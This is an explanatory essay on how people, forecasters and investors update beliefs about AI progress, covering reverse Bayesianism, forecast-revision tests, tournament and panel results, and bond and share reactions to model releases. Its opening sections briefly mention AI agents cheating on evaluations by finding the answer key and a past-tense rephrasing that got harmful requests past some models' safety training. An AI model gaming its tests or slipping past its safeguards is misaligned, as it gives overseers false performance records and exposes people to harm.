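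Ortoleva's analyst already had the right model on her list, but people sometimes discover a possibility they had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, model this as growing awareness. In their model, a new possibility takes some probability from the old ones but leaves their relative likelihoods unchanged. Suppose a company thinks an AI agent has a 60% chance of solving a task and a 40% chance of failing. It then learns that agents sometimes find the answer key, and gives that a probability of 25%. The old figures fall to 45% and 30%, still in a ratio of three to two. The theory doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get.

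Karni and Vierø also cover the discovery of a new link between an action and a consequence, which can show that a supposedly impossible event is possible. One example is the finding that putting a harmful request in the past tense could get around some models' safety training. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend this work to discoveries that rule out things people had thought possible.

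The answer-key example also shows how the rule can fail. If agents have been cheating, some of the successes behind the company's 60% were probably not real, so the ratio of three to two should fall as well. Keeping the old ratio makes sense only if the discovery doesn't cast doubt on the old records. In an experiment on unforeseen events, Christoph Becker and colleagues found that people did not systematically depart from the rule when the new world kept elements of the old one. They contrast this with a possible regime change. In AI, discoveries about cheating, leaked test questions or a badly chosen harness usually cast doubt on earlier results.

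Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, argues that a rational person can keep a belief despite contrary evidence by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, one of the background assumptions that connect the belief to the evidence. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that a model lacks some ability and thinks there is a 30% chance that the test questions leaked into its training data. The model would pass 90% of the time if it had the ability or had seen the questions, and would otherwise always fail. If it passes, the sceptic's doubt should fall only to 55%, while the suspicion of a leak should rise to 68%. Both changes follow from Bayes' rule, though the sceptic may look stubborn. The sceptic should still be willing to say what would count against the leak explanation. For example, a leak couldn't explain a pass on newly written questions.

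### Which condition AI fits

Massey and Wu predicted in their 2003 chapter that a company in the fast-changing technology sector would tend to underreact to new market data, and that an electric utility would tend to overreact to rumours of new regulation. AI's rapid progress doesn't necessarily mean frequent regime shifts, so the prediction for technology companies may not apply to everyone who follows AI. Epoch AI's general index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024. A forecaster who expects that rate has seen no regime shift, although the models have improved, while a user who thinks of AI as a fixed list of things it can and can't do sees one every few months. The probability of a regime shift is therefore higher for the user than for the forecaster watching the same models.

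Mythos completed AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. If the true success rate had still been as low as 1%, three or more successes would have occurred in about one in 9,000 sets of ten attempts. The result was therefore strong evidence that models had become better at that task, but much weaker evidence that they could break into a defended bank.

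A viral demonstration is weak evidence of a real change because people post their most impressive clips whether or not the technology has shifted. Suppose a striking clip has a 95% chance of appearing in a month with a real shift and an 80% chance in a month without one. If a viewer initially thinks a shift is 10% likely, seeing the clip should raise that estimate only to about 12%. The quality of the clip hardly matters, because the viewer would probably have seen an equally good one without a shift.

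If people neglect the system, they will respond to AISI's result and the clip in much the same way, underreacting to the result and overreacting to the clip. This is an extrapolation from experiments with urns of coloured balls, which didn't test it directly. If the findings on practice also carry over, people who follow AI closely may get better at taking strong evidence seriously but no better at ignoring weak evidence.

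People also have a stake in the answer, unlike the participants who guessed about urns. Massey and Wu expected established shops to be slow to see the rise of online retail, and technology investors to look for signs of it. A company that has just retrained its staff on one set of tools has a reason to regard a new model as hype, and the company selling that model has a reason to call it a major advance.

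### When q and p are themselves in dispute

Massey and Wu could tell when someone had underreacted because they had set the odds themselves, but nobody has set the odds for AI. If two people see the same encouraging result, they can reach very different conclusions. One thinks there was a 5% chance of a shift and that such results are right 60% of the time, so she ends up at 7%. The other starts with 20% and 90%, and ends up at 69%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They disagree about the system, and the result alone can't settle that. The argument over whether Mythos was on trend was partly of this kind, since Marcus and Todd disagreed about how far to rely on an estimated index score.

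The urns were simpler in other ways. Each ball was a separate draw, but articles about AI often repeat the same news. If seven articles appear on the same day and a reader in the stable, noisy world treats them as independent signals, she should put the chance of a shift at 26%. If all seven repeat one company's announcement, they count as one signal, and the chance is still about 3%. The urn could also switch only once, whereas AI users may still be getting used to one change when the next arrives, and what they learned from the last one may no longer apply.

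Behaviour is also a poor guide to belief when overreacting and underreacting lead to unequal losses. If a bank would lose 1 unit by taking a needless precaution and 20 by missing a threat, it should act once the probability of the threat passes about 5%. An outsider might call that an overreaction even though the bank's beliefs were accurate.

Massey and Wu advise organisations to put more resources into studying their environment, including how reliable its signals are and how often it changes. For a new AI result, that means asking how likely the result would be if nothing had changed. Li and colleagues suggest that a waiting period before reacting could reduce false alarms, but AI capabilities can grow substantially during the wait. At the doubling rate that AISI estimates, the 80% time horizon grows by about 64% in three months.

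Researchers can't score AI forecasters against Bayes' rule, the way Massey and Wu scored their students, because there are no agreed values for q and p. They can instead compare forecasts with what happened. A single miss proves little, because unlikely things happen, but a long run of misses in the same direction is much harder to explain by chance.

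## How expert forecasts have moved since 2022

A forecast can be wrong because nobody could have known better at the time, or because the forecaster was slow to respond to available evidence. You can't tell which from the error alone, so economists who study forecasts of inflation and growth look at how forecasters revised their numbers before the outcome was known.

### Testing whether people revise enough

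Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare a group's latest revision with the error that remains after it. Call the outcome x, the group's previous average forecast F₀ and its current one F₁. They fit a line through many such cases:

x − F₁ = a + b(F₁ − F₀) + noise

If forecasters make full use of the news, b is zero, because a revision they have already made shouldn't help anyone predict their next mistake. If b is positive, they tend to revise in the right direction but not far enough, and if it is negative, they tend to overshoot.

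The slope also gives the size of the problem. Suppose each forecaster sees a noisy signal of x, puts weight G on it and leaves weight 1 − G on the old forecast. The noise cancels out across a large group, so the average forecast becomes

F₁ = (1 − G)F₀ + Gx

The revision is then G(x − F₀) and the remaining error is (1 − G)(x − F₀). Dividing the second by the first gives

b = (1 − G)/G

A slope of 1 means that forecasters put half their weight on new information. If the average forecast for a benchmark score is 40% and the score will turn out to be 80%, the average forecast moves to 60%, which leaves an error as large as the revision. With a slope of 0.25, the weight on new information (G) is 0.8 and the forecast moves to 72%. Economists call this slow adjustment of average forecasts information rigidity, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko found it throughout US and international data on professional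 forecasters and other groups.

If signals are noisy, the average forecast can move slowly even though each forecaster is right to update only partly, and only someone who sees all the forecasts can tell that the average lags. The same formula holds if some people update fully and the rest keep their old number, with G as the share who updated. Fuhrer (2019), in *Intrinsic expectations persistence*, looked at individual forecasters and rejected both explanations. He found that they anchor to their own past forecasts of inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth, even allowing for what they could have known at the time. If he is right, individual forecasters could do better by moving further from their last number.

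The regression requires known outcomes, so it can't yet be run on forecasts about AI in 2040. A related check, whether one revision predicts the next, requires only the forecasts. In the benchmark example with G at one half, the average forecast goes from 40 to 60 to 70 to 75, so each revision is half the previous one. A forecaster who had used all the news the first time would have no further revisions to make. But this check requires at least three dated forecasts of the same event, for many events, and AI forecasting has few such series. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, also lists a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses.

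### When a change of mind is predictable

Unbiased forecasts shouldn't drift predictably in one direction. If a forecaster expects her estimate to be ten points higher next year, on average, she has a reason to raise it by ten points today.

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes people breaking this rule when they think about AI. After trying a newly released, better model, many become much more worried that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The change makes sense if better models surprised them. But Carlsmith had expected better models and still noticed a gut reaction to them, as if he hadn't quite believed his own forecast.

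Carlsmith explains that a good forecast can be more likely to rise than to fall, provided the possible fall is proportionately larger. In an example he credits to Katja Grace, a passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, she will see a sign saying so after the first mile. She thinks a waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so she puts her risk of death at 8%. There is an 80% chance that she will see no sign and raise this to 10%, and a 20% chance that she will see the sign and lower it to zero. She can predict that she will probably become more worried, but her expected change is zero because the likely 2-point rise balances the unlikely 8-point fall (0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8).

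This balance limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. A probability should have at most a one in x chance of ever growing x-fold, so someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 10% chance that they will ever put it at 10%. Carlsmith had once put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if such systems arrive. He expected to think the risk was much higher than that when he faced such a system, so he concluded that 5% was too low.

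The argument works only if the later belief is likely to be the better one. Someone afraid of flying may know that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but Carlsmith agrees that they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. The same applies to anyone who expects a slick demonstration to sway them more than it should. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more because he will have seen more evidence by then, but he says this is a judgement call.

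Forecasters can also move too much without drifting in either direction. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) provide a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). If the person follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For the first mile of the boat trip, both come to 0.0016. A forecaster who twice goes from 30% to 60% and back has a movement of 0.36 but is no more certain than when she started. A good forecaster might do that on one question through bad luck, but one who does it on many questions is probably overreacting.

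### The misses of 2022

The clearest evidence of how far AI forecasts have missed comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that actually happened:

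| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four occurring, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so a person who misjudged that in 2022 would have missed on every row of the table. The misses are therefore closer to one big mistake than to four separate ones, and the gap between the groups on AI may also reflect a single difference of opinion.

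The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain the mistake. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured.

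Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecast was substantially more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

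The accurate forecasters did not agree about the long-term dangers, and the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk was close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall, so the experts' better forecasts of AI benchmarks are a weak reason to prefer their view of AI risk.

### The same people, nine months later

The tournament's scores show how wrong people were in 2022, but not how quickly they changed their minds afterwards. Measuring that requires asking the same people the same question again. The institute has done this since mid-2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the American public.

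One repeated question uses a ten-level scale of technological importance, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, for AI's impact by 2040. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), agriculture is at level 9 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with answers from April and May 2026. The comparison includes 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times:

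| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters started lower than the experts and closed more than half of the gap. In 2025 they most often rated "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level, but by 2026 they most often chose "technology of the century". The public's forecasts hardly changed, so their gap with the experts' widened from 0.68 to 0.81.

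These averages combine increases and decreases. While 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. Some of those who moved may have reacted to different news or weighed the same news differently. Others may simply have answered differently the second time, as people often do with vague scales.

A rise of 0.20 in nine months isn't evidence that panelists underreacted, even though METR's 80% time horizon would have grown more than fourfold in that period at AISI's estimated doubling rate. Panelists may already have expected that growth in 2025, and nobody will know the right answer until 2040.

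The panel's short-range forecasts are easier to judge. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's chart was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Mythos to the chart at 3.1 hours. That exceeded the public's median forecast and came within 0.4 hours of the other two, with more than seven months of 2026 remaining.

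The horizon would have had to double about every seven months to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December. At AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months, it would reach about six hours. Many panelists may not have seen that estimate, which AISI published in May, but METR's chart was public. As in the tournament, a simple trend line would probably have been more accurate than their forecasts, although one strong model isn't enough to establish that.

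The longer-range forecasts are further from the trend. The median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. At AISI's rate, it would reach eight hours in late 2026 or early 2027. Together, the experts' two medians imply that the horizon will double every seven months until the end of 2026 and then about every three years. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believes this. Progress could slow down, but anyone who holds both forecasts should be able to explain why it would slow so sharply.

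The panel had also underestimated progress in coding the previous winter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* covers forecasts from November and December 2025 for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

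The test was too small to be strong evidence of five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, so the new model added only two to the total. Five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%. The forecast was still too low, because the institute counts the best score on record.

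### What a forecast is a forecast of

A mistake in the panel's first report affected how people read its headline result. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute mistakenly reported as a 23% chance of that scenario.

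Critics objected that a scenario can be the best match of the three without coming true and, more seriously, that a share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that she will win the election. Similarly, a panelist could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The correction was right, but the experts' probabilities are still unknown because the institute never asked for them.

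The spring 2026 question on artificial general intelligence (AGI) also depends on a vote, but panelists did give a probability. They estimated the chance that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year in which this would happen if it does. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

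The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century and, assuming it does, an even chance that it arrives by 2050. Together these imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts gave a 75% chance of arrival on the same assumption. The 2050 date could move if panelists became stricter or more lenient about what counts as AGI, even if their view of the technology stayed the same.

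Forecasters sometimes predict that AI will pass a test early because they think the test is weak. In another survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. The institute's summary called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many of them expected an early win because of how the test works. The test compares AI systems with a human result from 2024, includes many questions on weather, sport and finance, and lets new systems enter every two weeks, so one may eventually win by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but its evidence comes from the forecasters' own written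 reasons.

Questions about public events leave less room for this kind of dispute. In the panel's ninth survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. It also asked about cybercrime and about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population. A restriction would leave an official record, whereas the panel may argue about whether AGI has arrived for years after some members think it has.

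### Other surveys and models

Older surveys show larger revisions than the panel made. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median answer moved 13 years earlier between the two surveys, to 2047. Katja Grace and colleagues published the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). OpenAI released ChatGPT between the surveys, which may account for part of the change.

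Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking the same question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the whole revision. If both surveys used the same wording, this can't explain the change between them, but it does make 2047 an unreliable date to plan around. The researchers' date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, which is still 69 years after 2047, their date for machines that beat humans at everything. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the time it takes to put a technology to use. That delay seems very long, because such machines would by definition also be better than people at putting technology to use, so some of the gap probably comes from what respondents think of when they read each question.

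A median could also move because different people answered. Two surveys of a profession don't necessarily reach the same people, whereas the institute can compare each panel member's answer with their earlier one. The same problem affects Metaculus, a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it later. Sarma and colleagues report that its estimates for general AI have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even for versions of the question that require robotics. People who join the site because they are excited about AI could bring the estimate forward without anyone changing their mind.

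Sarma and colleagues consider the long-run shift more convincing because surveys, prediction platforms and computing-based models all moved in the same direction. This agreement provides some support, but less than it seems to, because the people behind all three read the same papers and try the same products. RAND's report is a secondary source. Language models drafted most of it, and researchers supervised the drafting and checked the facts.

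The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has overestimated the pace of AI progress, whereas the tournament's participants underestimated it. In a summer 2026 update, the group estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its forecasters still moved their own dates slightly earlier than in their previous update, which was consistent with that estimate because the scenario wasn't everyone's best guess. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, had put the median date for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the scenario did.

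Their new method can give forecasts more than a year apart when people disagree about how much AI speeds up coding today. They use it to predict when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They take the current speed-up as a multiple, subtract one, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, thinks that AI makes engineers twice as fast today, that the remainder doubles every five months, and that companies will reach the milestone when the speed-up is 20 times. The remainder would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months. Under the same assumptions about growth and the milestone, it would take about 33 months if the speed-up today is only 1.2 times, and about 13 months if it is four times, as Anthropic's employees estimated in an internal survey.

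Kokotajlo was struck that this method agreed with two others, one based on time horizons and the other on company revenue, and became somewhat more confident. However, the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They say they tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland saw the output of the simple version before settling on his inputs.

The group's members had not been consistent about whether to allow for government intervention. They now forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government could delay the milestone by several years without making their forecast wrong.

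## How investors reprice after a model release

Investors can trade on a new model the day it comes out, and they lose money if they misjudge it. Share and bond prices may therefore show how a large group revises its expectations within days of a release, whereas surveys of AI forecasters come out months apart and respondents rarely lose anything by being slow. But prices move every day for many other reasons, so economists first have to estimate how much of a change came from the release.

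### How an event study works

They usually do this with an event study. The economist chooses an event window, the days on which the news could have affected the price, and an earlier estimation window, which shows how the share normally moves with the market. The second window gives a normal return for each day of the first. Subtracting it from the actual return leaves the abnormal return, which the economist treats as the effect of the news. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, uses the standard formula:

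abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

R is the share's return that day and M is the return on a benchmark, such as a market index. α is the share's average drift, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the benchmark. Gong estimates both from about 100 trading days ending roughly a month before the event.

Suppose a software company has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, and a rival AI agent comes out on the second of three days:

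| Day | Market | Normal return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.0% | −0.4% |
| 2 | −1.0% | −1.2% | −6.2% | −5.0% |
| 3 | +0.5% | +0.6% | +1.0% | +0.4% |
| Total | −1.0% | −1.2% | −6.2% | −5.0% |

The market accounts for 1.2 points of the loss, which leaves 5 points for the news. Whether 5 points is unusual depends on how much the share normally moves. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5 points a day, the standard deviation over three days is about 2.6 points, and a move of 5 points or more would occur by chance in about one three-day period in 18.

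Even a perfectly measured abnormal return captures only the part of a release's effect that investors had not already priced in. Suppose the agent will cut the company's value from $100 to $90 a share, and investors already think its release is 80% likely. The shares will trade at $92, so they will fall only 2.2% when it is released. That day's return alone would greatly understate the agent's 10% effect on the company's value.

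The choice of window can also change the result. Gong studied the market's response in February 2026 to Anthropic's claims that AI agents could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks still rely on. For eight companies that sell services for these systems, including IBM and Accenture, the average abnormal return was −0.9% over 24 and 25 February. Including Monday 23 February makes it −6.4%, so most of the effect comes from that day. CNBC covered the story that Monday, but FXStreet's *Despite NASDAQ sell-off, software stocks recoup losses on Thursday* (2026) attributes most of the day's fall in software shares to a gloomy report on AI from Citrini Research, which had come out the day before. Investors read both pieces of news that morning, so changing the window cannot separate their effects.

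Gong's benchmark consists of seven technology companies, including Salesforce and Intuit, whose shares had fallen because of fears about AI. Treating those declines as normal removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

### What bond yields should do, and what they did

A share price depends on a company's future profits and on how much investors value future money relative to money today, and AI could change either. A US government bond pays a fixed amount, so its price mostly reflects how much investors value future money. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) used bonds to study whether investors take seriously the possibility that AI will greatly change living standards or threaten human survival.

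Their argument starts with why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in 20 years has less reason to save, and so does someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then. If people want to save less, the government has to offer a higher yield (the annual return on a bond) to find buyers. In simplified form, their model says:

yield ≈ ρ + γg + δ − u

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected annual growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. δ is the annual probability of an event after which bond payments are worthless. The last term, u, reflects uncertainty about growth, which lowers yields because people save more as a precaution.

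If ρ is 1%, γ is 2, g is 1.5% and the other terms are zero, the yield is 4%. It rises to 7% if investors come to expect growth of 3%, or if they still expect 1.5% but see a 3% chance of extinction each year. The same chance of unlimited plenty would have the same effect as extinction, because nobody would need the bond payments in either case. Andrews and Farboodi call these outcomes "bliss" and "doom", and point out that one can't tell from asset prices which of them investors expect.

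A release that makes either outcome seem closer should therefore raise yields, unless it also makes people much less certain about growth. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell instead. For most of the Treasury yields they examined, the median change across 15 releases in 2023 and 2024 was a fall of more than 0.1 percentage points from 15 trading days before the release to 15 days after.

In a revised version of their paper from July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi examined bond yields around 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. To allow for other news, they checked how often changes as large occurred around 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, the falls in yields were unlikely to be chance, even after a correction for testing many bonds at once (p = 0.039). With 30 days on each side, chance was a more plausible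 explanation (p = 0.132). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for general AI earlier.

The estimated change in beliefs is hard to accept at face value. In the model, the average release lowered either the annual probability of doom or bliss by 0.098 percentage points or expected annual growth by 0.049 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year, which implies about a 26% chance of doom or bliss within ten years. The second adds up to a cut of 1.5 points in expected annual growth, which is most of the growth a rich economy normally has. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the estimates may seem surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

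Good news about AI could also lower yields. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, a 2026 post, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. If so, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price. Yields might also fall if the gains from AI go mostly to wealthy households, which save more of their income. The fall in yields suggests that investors saw the releases as economically important, but it doesn't show whether they expected more growth or less.

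### Open models and closed models

Almost all of those 30 releases were of closed models, which people can use only through a service that the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) covers 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. Across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant.

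This is a problem for using yields to measure how capable investors think AI will become, because open and closed models use similar technology. Björkegren checked whether a model's test score, its distance from the best model at the time or, for open models, Chinese origin explained the difference. None did so consistently, and neither did changes in the Metaculus date. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's finding, although they used a different set of releases.

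Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to lead more companies to borrow for their own AI systems. Björkegren also says the two kinds of release may have coincided with different economic news. The evidence for a fall around closed releases is stronger than for a rise around open ones. When he used medians, most of the rise around open releases was within the range that random dates produced.

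A few dozen releases also provide less evidence than the same number of separate events would, because their windows overlap. In the longer version of their test, Andrews and Farboodi fit 30 windows of 61 trading days into a period of about 800, so the average day belongs to more than two windows. When windows overlap, the statistical model divides a day's change in yields among the releases by assuming that their effects add together.

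### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Individual companies' shares show more clearly what investors thought had changed. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, and Kimi K3, compares two Chinese open-weight models that came close to the best of their time. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. American share indices fell by almost the same amount each time, but the biggest losers were different:

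| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese laboratory) | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese laboratory) | no figure | −17.1% |

Taboga attributes the difference to cost. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported training R1's base model for about $5.6 million. If building and running a frontier model had become that cheap, the industry might need far fewer chips. Kimi K3's output cost $15 per million tokens, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used so many tokens that a standard set of tests cost only 29% less to run. Its release therefore added another strong supplier at roughly the existing price, which was bad for laboratories that had little else to sell. Alibaba,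 Tencent and Xiaomi also develop models but have other large businesses, and their shares either fell slightly or rose.

The explanation is plausible, but the contrast is less clear than it appears in the table. Taboga has no January 2025 prices for the two laboratories that lost most in 2026, so nobody can tell whether investors would have sold them then too. The figures are also raw returns, not adjusted for market moves. Subtracting the Nasdaq 100's return, as a rough estimate of the normal return, gives Nvidia an abnormal return of about −14% for R1 and only −1.5% for Kimi K3. The July window also included a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, so Kimi K3 may explain little of that 1.5-point difference.

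Investors reacted to Kimi K3 immediately, but Nvidia's big fall came a week after R1's release. An event window closing three trading days after the release would have missed it. DeepSeek had published the training cost even earlier, in a technical report on 27 December. Prices moved only after early figures on R1's use and outside analyses of the model had circulated. Investors may have been quicker in 2026 because they had learned from R1 what to look for.

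Investors' fear about chip demand turned out to be wrong over the following year. Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier, as cheaper models led people to use far more AI. The 17% fall in its share price could still have been a fair response to a real risk that didn't materialise.

### The software selloff of 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plugins that adapted Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, to fields such as law and finance. Thomson Reuters and LegalZoom each fell by more than 15% the following Tuesday, according to Zahn's ABC News report *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week* (2026). ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* reports that companies in the S&P 500 software and services index lost $830 billion in value over six straight days of decline. Investors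 feared that businesses would use AI agents instead of paying for specialised software.

A three-day window centred on the release would have ended on Monday and missed those falls, which came the next day. Starting with the plugins may also be too late, because Semafor's *Claude’s new AI agent pushes down software stocks* (2026) reported in mid-January that the agent's original release had already lowered software shares.

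Prices later recovered. According to CNA's *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (2026), the index lost more than 26% between late January and its low in April, but by 6 October it was up 5% for the year and at its highest level since November 2025. Axios' *Software stocks make a comeback* (2026) reported that a separate fund of about 130 software and IT shares had reached a record in late August.

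Several analysts took the recovery as a sign that the fears had been largely overstated. They may be right, but investors had also received new information. Forecasts of the sector's 2026 earnings growth rose from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6%, and some security companies' shares more than doubled as customers spent heavily on protection.

Some of the pessimism also seems to have lasted. *What happened to software stocks after the AI-driven “SaaSpocalypse”?* (2026), by the broker Hargreaves Lansdown, reports that the median software share in the S&P 500 cost 26.6 times its expected annual profit at the start of the year. By autumn the multiple was about 17, slightly lower than in April, so much of the recovery came from higher profit forecasts. Investors were still paying less than before for each dollar of expected profit, which suggests they remained worried about the more distant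 future.

### What a price mixes together

A software company's shares may fall after a release because investors were surprised by what the new agent can do, or because they expected the ability but not a competitor's low price for it. Their expectations about government also matter. When Kimi K3 came out, futures linked to OpenAI fell by 5.0% and those linked to Anthropic by 1.8%. An investor who thought Kimi K3 was excellent could still have held both, expecting Western governments to restrict the use of Chinese models. These futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few traders may set the price.

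A price also doesn't show which future ability investors have in mind. Yields fell when Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier, but didn't rise when they moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the date is too narrow a measure. The forecast probability that human-level AI will exist by 2040, a broader question, rose around three of the 13 supposedly disappointing releases and fell around one. Bond investors may have seen even those releases as mildly good news about AI.

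In January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%, while those of Amazon and Meta, two of the largest buyers of AI chips, rose by 0.2% and 1.9%. This suggests that investors thought AI had become cheaper to build, which would hurt the company that sells the chips and help the companies that buy them. If investors had simply lost confidence in AI, they would probably have sold all three.

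## How users judge an AI system from a few examples

Someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot with a tenancy agreement has less evidence than an investor pricing a software company. They may have seen it write a good cover letter and get a train time wrong, and must guess from those two answers how well it will handle a task they can't easily check.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such guesses the human generalization function. They write it as b(x | x′, f), which is a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will get question x right, given that the person has seen its answer to another question, x′.

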